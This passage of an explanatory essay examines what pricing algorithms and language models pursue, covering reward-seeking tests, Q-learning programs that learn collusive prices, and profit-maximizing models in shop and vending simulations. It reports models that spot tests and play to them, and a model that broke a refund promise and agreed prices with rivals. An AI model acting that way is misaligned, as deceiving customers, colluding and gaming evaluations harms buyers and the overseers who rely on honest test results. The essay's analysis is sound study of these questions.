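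The rich uncle's promise would be a better test. If a model believed that its score could no longer affect its training, its release or anything else, it would have a reason to pursue the score only if it valued the score for its own sake. But a model that kept pursuing it might be acting out of habit, like the rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants. The model would also have to believe the promise, and Højmark and colleagues report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, that models can be suspicious of claims in their instructions. Some recognize that a conflict between grader and user is a test, and choose the user because they expect the test to reward that.

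### Programs that learn prices from profit

For some pricing programs, the score is profit itself. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment with programs that use *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action has proved in each situation. Suppose a bakery's program has a stored value of $2,000 for charging $6 when its rival charged $6 the day before. The program charges $6 and makes a profit of $120, and the best value in its table for the next day's situation is also $2,000. It then updates the stored value:

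0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × ($120 + 0.95 × $2,000) = $2,002.

The 0.95 makes later profit count for a little less. After many updates, each stored value becomes an estimate of the total discounted profit that will follow from a price. The program usually picks the price with the highest value, though early on it often tries others at random. Its table explicitly represents the criterion, and its procedure does not treat profit as a means to anything else. In that limited sense it pursues profit for its own sake, as a firm's decision rule can.

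A seller that aims at profit over time can choose a different price from one that aims at today's profit. In the earlier example of two bakeries, the number of loaves each sells per day is 12 minus twice its own price in dollars plus its rival's price. If both charge $4, neither can gain by changing its price alone, and each makes $32 a day. If both charge $6, each makes $36. A bakery that cuts its price from $6 to $4.50 while its rival stays at $6 makes $40.50 that day. But if the rival responds and both then charge $4 forever, the first bakery's discounted total is about $649, compared with $720 if both had stayed at $6.

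Calvano and his colleagues' programs usually learned to keep prices high, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. Their average profits were about 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the most the firms could earn together, which would be roughly $35 in the example. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to do this.

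High prices alone do not show that a program looks ahead. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that gave no weight to future profit. If a program learned only from the price it had charged, prices could still end up close to the monopoly level. If it also worked out what other prices would have earned, prices became competitive. To know what such a program is pursuing, we have to look at how it learns as well as the prices it sets.

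The table also represents less than Victor's forecast does, because it contains an estimate of profit for each price but nothing about costs or customers. If flour became more expensive, Victor could recalculate at once, while the program would have to try its prices again and correct its estimates slowly. The program pursues profit because its designers chose a method that stores estimates of profit and acts on them. Training only supplied the figures, whereas o3's interest in graders seems to have emerged from training.

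### Language models told to make a profit

A language model can pursue profit even though profit played no part in its training, because someone can tell it to. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told language models to set prices that would maximize long-run profit in a simulated market. The models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Small changes to other parts of the prompt, such as a reminder that undercutting a rival usually sells more, affected how high the prices went.

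A model's instructions can also conflict with tendencies it acquired in training. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, told it to make a profit, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let staff talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers. The managers in Huck and colleagues' delegation experiment likewise already had goals of their own when they received their contracts.

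Newer models have followed such instructions much more closely. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the shop, also runs a simulated vending business in which it tells models to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance after a year. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. In a version with competing vending machines, it agreed on prices with its rivals. No real customer lost money, so a model that recognized the simulation might treat people differently in a real shop. The improvement may come as much from greater skill as from closer attention to the goal.

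The bank balance is a proxy for profit. A model that follows the instruction exactly should stop buying stock near the end of the year, because $200 of crisps left in the machine adds nothing to the balance, though it would still be worth something to a real business. An owner who notices this can add a sentence about unsold stock to the instruction, just as the bakery chain can rewrite a bonus formula. To correct a Q-learning program in the same way, she would have to change the figure it learns from and have it relearn its prices.
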